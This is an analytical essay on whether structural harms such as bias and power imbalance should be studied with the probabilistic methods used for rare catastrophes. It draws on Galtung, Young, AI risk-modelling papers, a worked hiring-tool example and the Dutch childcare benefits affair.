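# Whether structural harms such as power imbalance, worker lack of agency and bias should be analysed with the same methods as low-probability catastrophic risks

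## Two kinds of harm and the methods used to study them

Structural harm comes from the normal working of institutions, markets or technical systems, often without a single wrongdoer or event. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the usual examples are unequal power, workers' loss of control over their work, and software that treats some groups worse than others. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as millions of deaths, from causes like war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Some researchers treat both kinds of harm as one subject. Others think that methods built for rare catastrophes miss what is wrong with structural harms, or that extending the methods to cover both makes them less useful for either.

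Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the same methods", which can mean at least four things:

- One definition of risk. Do a biased welfare system and an engineered pandemic both count as risks in the same sense, for instance as a possible harm with a size and a probability?
- One set of tools. Should analysts take the techniques that engineers developed for reactor accidents and use them on hiring software or warehouse work?
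- One severity scale, meaning a ranking of harms by size that lets different kinds of harm be compared. Where does losing a job unfairly stand relative to an injury or a death?
- One institution. Should the same regulator, law or company team be responsible for both?

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the rest. For example, a workplace safety agency may be responsible for preventing both slow-developing lung disease and chemical explosions, but study the disease with medical records and the explosions with engineering models.

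### Harm without a culprit

The idea of structural harm draws heavily on the work of the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) defines violence by its result, as anything avoidable that keeps people's actual bodily and mental condition below what it could be. A death from tuberculosis therefore counts as violence today, when the world has the medical resources to prevent it, but not in the eighteenth century, when it was probably unavoidable. Galtung called violence personal or direct when an identifiable person commits it, and structural when no such person exists. He wrote that structural violence "shows up as unequal power and consequently as unequal life chances". One of his examples is a society in which the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes.

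This definition does not depend on intention, and Galtung thought that ethical systems concerned mainly with intended harm were "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose". He also argued that deaths from war and group conflict vary widely from year to year, while structural violence stays fairly steady because social structures seldom change overnight. This difference matters for method. He called structural violence "the tranquil waters". People notice the fluctuations and miss the steady violence, though there may be much more of it.

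In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003) approaches the subject through responsibility. She tells the story of Sandy, a sales clerk and single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer is turning the building into condominiums. Flats near her job cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. But the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has, and she now faces homelessness. Nobody in the story breaks a rule, and one letting agent even goes out of his way to help her.

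Young argues that Sandy's trouble is not bad luck like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing predictably results from how planners, lenders, builders and buyers normally act. Yet no one can trace it to any particular buyer or lender. The same is true on a larger scale of clothing made in sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) cites the retailer J.C. Penney, which had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, many with their own subcontractors. She defines structural injustice as a situation in which institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving other people power or plenty. She calls it "a kind of moral wrong", separate from an individual's misdeeds or a state's deliberate repression.

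Galtung describes a gap between two conditions, which a statistician can at least try to measure. It is much less clear what unit would be used to measure the wrong that Young describes.

Later writers have questioned whether structural harm is always unjust and whether it always lacks a culprit. Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), argues that a structure can harm people without doing them an injustice. When millions of shoppers start to buy online, existing shops lose trade, but an owner who still makes a decent profit may not have suffered an injustice. Wolff also follows Young in holding that a threat of harm is enough for structural injustice, even if the harm never happens. Maeve McKeown, in the same volume, argues that structural injustice sometimes has a culprit. In some cases nobody could have foreseen or remedied it, but in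 others powerful agents could remedy it and fail to, or keep it going because they profit from it. An investigator may therefore find responsible agents in some cases, though Sandy's story suggests otherwise.

### Counting structural violence in deaths

Köhler and Alcock (1976), in *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*, set out to count the deaths that come from inequality between countries. They began with the relation between income per person and life expectancy, which rises steeply with income among poor countries but hardly at all among rich ones. Alcock and Köhler (1979), in *Structural Violence at the World Level*, found that in poor nations each 7.7% increase in national product per person went with about one more year of life expectancy.

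The next step was to ask how long people would live if every country had the world's average income, and to read the answer off the curve. A country's yearly deaths are roughly its population divided by its life expectancy. The excess is therefore

deaths from inequality = P/L − P/L*

where P is the population, L the actual life expectancy and L* the life expectancy at the world average income. India in 1979 had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52 years, and L* was 70. That gives about 13 million deaths a year against 9.7 million, an excess of roughly 3.3 million. Summing over all countries for 1965 produced a total of 14 million. Fischer (2015), in *Structural Violence*, sets this against about 140,000 deaths in all the wars of that year, a ratio of a hundred to one, and considers it a low estimate because Köhler and Alcock had no data on inequality inside countries.

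The ratio is less solid than the total because it depends heavily on the year, as Galtung's remark about timing suggests. The same calculation for 1979 gives 11 million deaths, only about one and a half times the average yearly toll of the Second World War. The total has problems too. It assumes that poor countries given more income would move up the curve, although some of the things that separate them from rich countries (schools, clean water, competent government) might not come with higher income. The formula for deaths is also exact only for a population of constant size and age structure, and it overestimates deaths in a young, growing one. Høivik (1977) developed methods for changing populations in *The Demography of Structural Violence*. For 1970, he compared a potential life expectancy of 72 years with an actual 53 and calculated 18 million deaths a year.

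These researchers were building a severity scale. Galtung and Høivik had argued in 1971 that comparing violence that kills slowly with violence that kills quickly requires a common unit. They preferred years of life lost to deaths, because they considered a child's death a greater loss than an adult's. They said this measure covered only the part of structural violence that kills, so Sandy's homelessness would not count unless it shortened her life. In *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, Hillesund and Østby (2026) review later research on conflict and know of no attempt in that research to quantify structural violence as such. They attribute this to the breadth of the concept. The counts from the 1970s are best read as covering one measurable part of structural violence.

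Galtung's term drew early objections for its breadth. Hillesund and Østby recall the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's complaint that it seemed to cover everything Galtung disliked. The economist Kenneth Boulding, a friendlier critic, agreed that poverty deserved urgent attention. But he thought that calling it violence drew attention away from the structures that lead to actual violence, which he believed arise from quite different processes than poverty does. Writers on AI now have a separate term, structural risk, for something close to Boulding's concern. It means the chance that AI changes incentives or power relations in ways that make disaster more likely. Unlike a structural harm, which is already happening to someone, a structural risk may not have hurt anyone yet.

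### Disasters too rare to count

Mortality records are of little help in estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened, so engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries used probabilistic risk assessment. They split a disaster into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Present-day AI risk models also start from probabilistic risk assessment.

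An event tree runs forwards. The analyst starts from a first failure and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it, with one branch for success and one for failure. Here is a reactor accident in three steps, with invented numbers:

1. A cooling pipe bursts. The chance in any year is 1 in 1,000.
2. The emergency cooling then fails. The chance is 1 in 100.
3. The containment building then leaks. The chance is 1 in 10.

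Multiplying the three gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 that radioactive material escapes. Another branch, in which the emergency cooling fails but the building holds, has a yearly chance of 9 in 1,000,000.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and can supply the probabilities that the event tree needs. Suppose the emergency cooling fails if it has no power OR if a valve sticks. It has no power only if the mains supply is down AND the diesel generator does not start. If the chance of the first is 1 in 20 and the chance of the second is 1 in 10, the chance of having no power is 1 in 200. If the valve also sticks 1 time in 200, the chance that the cooling fails is about 1 in 100, which is the figure in the second step.

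The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose that whatever cuts the mains, such as a flood, always disables the diesel generator too. The chance of having no power is then 1 in 20, and an escape of radioactive material becomes more than five times as likely. The classical method also has a limit that better numbers cannot remove. As Jackson and colleagues point out, it assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does.

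Sandy's case could be drawn as an event tree in which her landlord sells, she finds no affordable flat near work, she spends her savings on a car, and the next landlord demands a deposit. The tree would be useful because it would show that a public guarantee for deposits breaks the chain at the last step. But every part of this system is doing what it normally does, so there is no failed component to find. The tree also takes as given the housing shortage, which is where Young locates the injustice. A larger tree could include the shortage, but it would need many more branches and probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

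Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, and it can be done with or without probabilities. In the chemical industry, for example, a team may go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed. The procedure does not require the harm to be rare or to involve an explosion, so hazard analysis is a more natural candidate for studying structural harms than a full probability model.

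### Two harms with the same expected size

The usual way to compare a frequent harm with a rare one is by expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. For example, a country might have factory smoke that kills 1,000 people every year and a laboratory with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that would kill 10 million.

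| | Factory smoke | Laboratory outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths when it happens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of happening at least once in a century | Certain | About 1% |
| Most likely death toll over a century | 100,000 | 0 |

The 1% comes from 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, which is just under 0.01. In 99 centuries out of 100, money spent on making the laboratory safer will look wasted to anyone who judges by results, while the effect of a filter on the factory chimneys will be visible in death records within a few years.

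The two harms also differ in how much people can learn from past records. If the smoke killed 10,000 people a year instead of 1,000, doctors would notice. If the laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year, the probability of a century without one is 99%. If the yearly chance is ten times higher, that probability is still about 90%, so a century without an outbreak is hardly evidence for one figure over the other. Past records are a good guide only where the pattern of deaths is stable. *Analysing risks to human lives*, a comparison of armed violence with disease by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states openly that it assumes this stability. The estimate for the laboratory has to rest on a model, and an error in the model may stay hidden until an outbreak happens.

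The two harms also differ in how they affect a society's ability to recover. A country that loses 1,000 people a year to smoke keeps its hospitals and government, and can still decide to close the factories. Ten million deaths in a few months could cripple the institutions that would have to organise the response. This is a fair reason to give the outbreak more weight than its expected harm alone would justify. However, a steady harm may go on for generations without the response that a sudden disaster compels. Fischer thinks that the media and society ignore structural violence because the suffering is so spread out.

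Expected harm also adds up deaths regardless of who dies. The smoke may fall year after year on one poor district, whose residents already have worse health and less money to move away. Analysts can partly correct this by reporting the total separately for each group, or by giving extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. That would change the severity scale, and the rest of the method could stay the same.

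I find no such repair for the question of whether the deaths are a wrong done to someone.

Wolff gives an example that closely fits the smoke case. If the pollution comes from households burning fallen wood gathered in the forest, people die, but it is hard to say that anyone has treated them unjustly. If it comes from factories that a planning board put beside a district whose residents had no say, most people would call it an injustice, even though 1,000 people die in both cases. Asking whether a harm is unjust also doesn't neatly separate structural harms from catastrophic ones. If a threat can be an injustice before any harm occurs, the people living around the laboratory may have a complaint even in the 99 centuries when nothing happens.

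Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral aims, give extra weight to disasters that would cause human extinction. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also removes all the generations that would have followed. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 10 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 800 lives a year, fewer than the factory smoke kills. Including 100 billion future people who would otherwise have lived raises it to 10,800. Critics reply that people who never exist cannot lose anything, and that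 nobody can forecast so far ahead with any confidence. The extra weight applies to the laboratory outbreak only if the outbreak is an existential risk, meaning that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It would also apply to a slow harm that could do the same, so whether it applies to small harms depends on whether they can add up to a collapse.

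## Risk models built for weapons and cyberattacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) grew out of a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance tried to work out what a good method for assessing large-scale AI risks would look like. European and Californian rules now call on developers of the most advanced AI to assess these risks, but mostly let them choose the method.

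Jackson and colleagues limit the paper to catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some of the ways people might lose control of an AI system. In a footnote, they place labour displacement and algorithmic bias out of scope, but add that some of the paper's questions about method may carry over to these harms, without specifying which questions. Someone could accept this point about methods without wanting a single severity scale or regulator for every kind of harm.

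The paper compares two methods, one that estimates the damage from particular attacks and one that sets thresholds. Krystal Jackson and Malcolm Murray were lead authors on the papers that proposed these methods and also helped to lead the comparison, so it reflects the designers' own view of their work.

### Estimating the yearly damage from one kind of attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three things: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

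1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Standard lists give 560 combinations, so the analysts drop implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military targets) and keep a representative few.
2. They split each scenario into steps that an expert could put a number on, such as getting into a network.
3. They estimate every number for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on past incidents.
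4. They pick indicators of what an AI system can do. For now these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. They estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. A computer draws a value for each number from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The result of this Monte Carlo simulation is a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

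Here is an invented example for ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 4% |
| Successful attacks per year | 30 | 72 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $144 million |

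No input rises by more than half, but the damage is 2.4 times as large. Someone who tested only whether AI makes a break-in more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

The accuracy of the numbers depends on the experts who supply them. As a check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it shows only that one person could spot planted errors, and the other nine figures could still be wrong. Expert time is also scarce. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question, so the team has experimented with AI systems that act as experts. Some people at the workshop were uneasy about that, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI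 systems.

Most current models also ignore correlations between steps, a problem that the flooded generator illustrated for reactors. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different steps rise together. Modelling these correlations properly gets much harder as parameters are added, since five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45.

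### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

AI companies' safety frameworks often use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" to describe how much help to an attacker makes a system too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such words with probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability, and an arrow from A to B means that B's probabilities depend on A's state.

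The smallest useful network has two variables (the numbers are again invented). A is whether AI systems can write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, as well as an expert fraudster can. Analysts think this 30% likely. B is whether losses from phishing reach a level that a regulator calls intolerable. The analysts put the chance of B at 40% if A is true and 10% if A is false, so the overall chance of intolerable losses is

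0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

Then a new test of an AI system comes back positive. Such a test is positive 90% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if A is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.56

and the chance of intolerable losses rises from 19% to 27%. If the regulator had promised to act at 25%, this one test would trigger action.

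A real network would have many more variables, including the quality of spam filters and the price of criminal software. Evidence for them can come from sources as different as experiments and expert opinion. For instance, the thresholds paper cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Where data are scarce, analysts can count an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations, which real observations then gradually outweigh.

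The network can't determine what "intolerable" means, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question, not a statistical one. They add that people mostly do not choose to bear these risks, and that those who bear them have little influence over the companies and governments that control them. Although the paper is about phishing, this is a point about unequal power.

The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. They differ more in the decisions they suit. A scenario-based estimate covers only a few of the many possible scenarios, so the workshop paper describes many current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound may be good enough for deciding which defence to pay for first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because the danger may lie in a scenario that nobody modelled.

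### A wider search for hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors can study a few threats in depth or many threats roughly, but rarely both. They choose breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The assessors work through a long list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They consider separately the harm from doing something too well and the harm from doing it badly. Then they trace a causal path from the system to the harm, working forwards from the system, backwards from the harm, or both.

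Assessors choose from nine likelihood bands, from better than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Using bands instead of exact probabilities is a sensible precaution against false precision, because nobody can tell a 1-in-3,000 chance of an unprecedented event from a 1-in-4,000 chance.

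This method covers bias, even though the harm involves no attacker and no single disastrous event. One of the paper's worked examples begins with an AI system whose diagnoses are skewed against some patients. Small harms accumulate as more people use the system. Other healthcare providers adopt similar systems, so the same group does badly everywhere, and medical practice adapts to the software until the damage shows up in public health.

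The summary at the end of the assessment is less suited to such harms. For each group of items, the report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached. This prevents an average from hiding a severe danger, but it can hide a moderate harm that is happening now if the same group includes a worse one that might never happen. The full log still records the moderate harm.

### Testing the footnote on a hiring tool

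Suppose that employers use a piece of software to screen 1 million job applicants a year, 20% of whom belong to one ethnic group. The tool rejects 80% of other applicants and 83% of equally qualified members of the group. The number of extra rejections is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 6,000 a year

Like the ransomware calculation, this one combines a number of occasions, a probability and a result, so in that sense one definition of risk covers both cases. The ransomware model is arguably closer to the hiring tool than to a reactor accident, since it also adds up many medium-sized harms in an ordinary year. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

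Tracing causal pathways is just as useful here as in cybersecurity, where Murray and colleagues want to find the steps in an attack at which a defence would do most good. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark people down for career breaks and for living in certain postcodes. If an audit finds that career breaks account for two of the three points, removing that penalty would prevent about 4,000 of the 6,000 rejections.

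Stating the uncertainty is still worthwhile, but here it is mainly about the size of the gap. Chance alone would move the yearly figure by only a few hundred, whereas if the gap could be anywhere from one to five percentage points, the estimate ranges from 2,000 to 10,000 extra rejections. Some of the uncertainty is not statistical, because someone has to decide what "equally qualified" means. For example, a career break may be relevant to a candidate's skills, or it may only show that the candidate had to look after a sick parent.

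Updating the model on data works much better for the hiring tool than for the catastrophes the method was designed for. Jackson and colleagues regard validation as one of the least developed parts of their field, because the disasters haven't happened and so there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. The hiring tool produces outcomes every day. With 1,000 comparable applicants from each group, a three-point gap could still be due to chance, as the standard error is about 1.7 points. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the tool screens that many members of the group in less than three weeks. The workshop's advice to revise a model when something important changes, and not just on fixed dates, also applies to the hiring tool. A new version of the software, for example, would be a good reason to measure the gap again.

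Other parts of the method serve no purpose here. As in Sandy's case, there is no first failure for an event tree to start from. There is also no rare final event, so effort spent estimating tiny probabilities would be wasted. In the bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use, the likelihood of some unfair rejections is at the top of the scale from the first week, so only the severity level is informative.

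A probability threshold fails for the same reason. Murray and colleagues give aviation as a model. The US regulator wants failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The hiring tool would break any such limit immediately. A regulator could instead limit the size of the gap, for example by asking employers to show with 95% confidence that it is below one point. Probability would then describe how sure the employer is about a present condition, rather than the chance of a future accident.

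Feedback is also hard to model. If the developer retrains the tool on its own decisions, its past rejections become evidence about who makes a good employee. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so analysts would have to add a new copy of each variable for every year, and the network would grow quickly.

The most serious problem is that the cyberattack models measure harm in dollars and add it up over everyone. If the number of places on the shortlist is fixed, someone else takes the place of every applicant the tool wrongly rejects. Equal treatment would move 4,800 places from other applicants to the disadvantaged group (fewer than 6,000, because everyone else's rejection rate would rise slightly), but the total number of people who get through would stay the same. An analyst who counted only total lost wages might therefore conclude that the tool does no harm. Reporting results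 by group works here, as it did for the factory smoke, but the analyst has to know in advance that the distribution matters and which groups to look at.

Even a count by group doesn't show how rejections are distributed among individuals. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each with its own independent tool. The chance of rejection by all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, for most applicants and 0.83^10, or about 16%, for members of the group. If all ten employers use the same tool and it always gives the same answer, the chances are 80% and 83%. The gap is smaller with a shared tool, but far more people from both groups are rejected by every employer. Wisakanto and colleagues do have a term for this mechanism, "correlation". It looks like the most structural part of the example, and an audit of any single employer would miss it.

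### Whether the models should stay narrow

Murray and colleagues limit their claims to cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control because these all involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that the method is valid for bias, labour market effects or diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. They also found that experts needed very detailed scenarios to give credible estimates, which meant covering fewer scenarios. Cybersecurity alone has 560 combinations, and each model takes up to a month of rare expertise, so adding more subjects would probably make the work on all of them worse.

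The example of the hiring tool suggests that the criteria don't separate risks quite as intended. The tool's harm follows a sequence of steps and is easier to measure than that of a cyberattack, though it involves no attacker. Labour displacement fits the criteria less well, since a lost job may result from thousands of separate decisions by firms, customers and competitors.

Scope has also narrowed outside risk modelling. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The report explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are looking at the broader concerns.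 The narrower scope does not separate structural harms from catastrophic ones, because it leaves out bias but still includes labour markets and a section on human autonomy.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone analyses the harms these models leave out. Critics of a narrow scope can reply that harms tend not to be managed if they are not modelled. Murray and colleagues expect their estimates to guide where scarce money for defence goes, and in that discussion a harm with no estimate is easily mistaken for one estimated at zero. The modellers' own writing supports this concern. According to the workshop paper, analysts often quantify what they have data for instead of what matters causally. The thresholds paper warns that companies may focus on spectacular and improbable attacks while ordinary ones get steadily worse. Wisakanto and colleagues make the broadest criticism,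 that narrow threat models overlook whole areas of possible harm to society.

These are arguments about what could go wrong, and none of the three papers documents a harm that people neglected because it had no risk model. The reply is also weaker than it seems for the hiring tool, because the tool needs an audit, and a count of 6,000 rejections is clearer than anything a fault tree would add. The danger is greater if a company or regulator assumes its list of modelled risks is complete. It could avoid that by listing the 6,000 rejections alongside the $144 million in ransomware damage, each in its own unit, although someone would then have to decide how much money a fair chance at a job is worth.

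## Bias: the Dutch childcare benefits affair examined with safety engineering

The hiring tool was hypothetical, and nearly all its harm came from the software. The Dutch childcare benefits affair was real, and its causes included a biased risk model, a harsh repayment rule, pressure to recover money, and courts that let the rule stand. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the affair led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The case is a hard test for methods built to analyse accidents, because official policy caused much of the families' ruin.

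### How small mistakes became large debts

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high earners up to 96% for the poorest. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The tax authority pays before it can check the claim and settles the account later. This relies on trust, which makes it easy to abuse. From 2011 the tax authority focused more and more on fraud, partly for political reasons. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

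The fullest account of how the tax authority used nationality is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Every month officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score. During the check, the tax authority could withhold payment and ask the parents for documents.

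One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the head of the benefits office, being a foreigner raised the score but was never enough by itself for a high score. Documents show that the model used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said that its use went back to 2013. Citizenship is somewhat relevant, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it counted foreign citizenship against people who were entitled to the benefit. The tax authority dropped the indicator when citizenship no longer helped predict errors.

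Officials also used nationality outside the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, which led the tax authority to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

These checks would have done less damage if the penalty had been proportionate to the mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share of the cost, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit. Poorer families received more support, so they had to repay more. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and a parent pays €100 too little. A poor family with 96% support then has to repay €14,400, while a rich family with one-third support has to repay €5,000. If officials had labelled a family as fraudulent and it owed more than €3,000, they also recorded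 deliberate intent or gross negligence, without verifying either. That barred the family from paying in instalments, so it had to find the full amount at once.

Amnesty International also reports that the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. This gave it a reason to reclaim as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had compensated about 70,000 children. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

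A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The data protection authority found three unlawful uses of nationality and judged two of them, including the one in the risk model, to be discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior finance minister, endorsed the authority's conclusions, and the IT news site Computable reported a fine of €2.75 million. But the government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since classifying people as Dutch or not Dutch uses their nationality.

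Most of the 42,000 parents who came forward probably got into trouble for reasons other than the model, for instance because the tax authority investigated a whole childcare agency. If the model sent officials 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2019, it picked out at most 8,400. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

### Looking for a broken part

A fault tree for the affair could start with a family having to repay everything because of a small mistake. This happens only if the tax authority selects the family for a check AND an official finds a mistake AND the full-repayment rule applies AND no court intervenes. The selection can come from the risk model OR a fraud investigation.

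In this small tree, removing the nationality indicator changes only one of the two routes to selection, whereas a fairer repayment rule would block every path to the outcome. An invented example has 80,000 Dutch families and 20,000 others. The tax authority checks 2% of the Dutch families and 4% of the others, and one family in ten in each group has made a small mistake.

| | Dutch families repaying everything | Other families repaying everything | Total |
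|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal checks, full repayment | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Equal checks, full repayment | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| Unequal checks, repayment in proportion to the mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the bias while keeping the number of checks the same only moves harm between groups, as with the hiring tool's fixed shortlist. Changing the repayment rule ends the ruinous debts, but foreigners still face twice as many checks. An audit of the risk model would find the unequal checks but could easily miss the repayment rule, which is a separate wrong.

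As in Sandy's case, though, an analyst who looks for failed components will find few. The model ranked applications as it had been trained to, and officials who reclaimed the whole benefit were following a rule that applied with a probability close to 1. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, an official advisory committee had already used the phrase "institutional bias" in 2019. The phrase describes how an organisation normally works, so an analyst cannot assign it a failure rate.

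Khlaaf (2023) similarly argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware safety methods assume parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software faults are systematic. A systematic fault has a definite cause and persists until someone changes the design. The Dutch repayment rule was systematic in this sense.

### Looking for missing control

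In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different view of accidents, in which safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact, and not only on whether each part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis that Leveson and a colleague, Thomas, built on this idea. Engineers have used it on aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants, so applying it to a benefits office is a direct test of whether one set of tools can serve both kinds of harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out its four steps:

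1. Decide what to prevent. Analysts list the losses that matter and the hazards, or conditions, that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around what they can influence. A firm repairing a roof, for example, can put up a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. It acts on something, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the situation that may be wrong.
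3. For each action, ask when it would be unsafe. Someone might take the action when they shouldn't, fail to take it, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Ask how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback or a mistaken belief, and write requirements that would prevent it.

For the Dutch affair, the losses could be that a family loses money it was entitled to, and that the state treats a family worse because of its nationality. If the boundary is wide enough to include the government and the courts, the analysis looks roughly like this:

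| Controller | Unsafe action | Problem with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Expects fraud detection to pay for itself | Recovered money is easy to count, but wrong accusations are not |
| Risk model | Gives foreigners a higher score | Learns from past cases, whose labels may be wrong |
| Officials | Reclaim the whole benefit over a small mistake | Cannot see why the model chose the family |
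| Families | Send the wrong documents, or none | Nobody tells them what is missing |
| Courts | Uphold full repayment | See single cases, long after the payments stopped |

Formally, the model only advised officials, but when it selected a family, payments could stop before anyone had found a mistake. Rismani and colleagues noticed the same shift in a hospital warning system, which changes from an adviser to a controller once doctors have to follow its alerts. An obvious requirement for the benefits office is to continue payments until an official has found something wrong.

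Families are controllers too, since they manage their own claims. To correct a mistake, they needed to know what it was, and the tax authority often refused to tell them. The officials themselves didn't know why the model had picked a case, so they could not have given a full explanation even if they had wanted to.

The courts were supposed to restrain the tax authority, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld judgments against victims. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the head of the data protection authority accuses the court of discrimination. In a fault tree, a court that reaches a decision counts as having done its job, whereas an analyst using STPA would check whether the decision kept the system safe.

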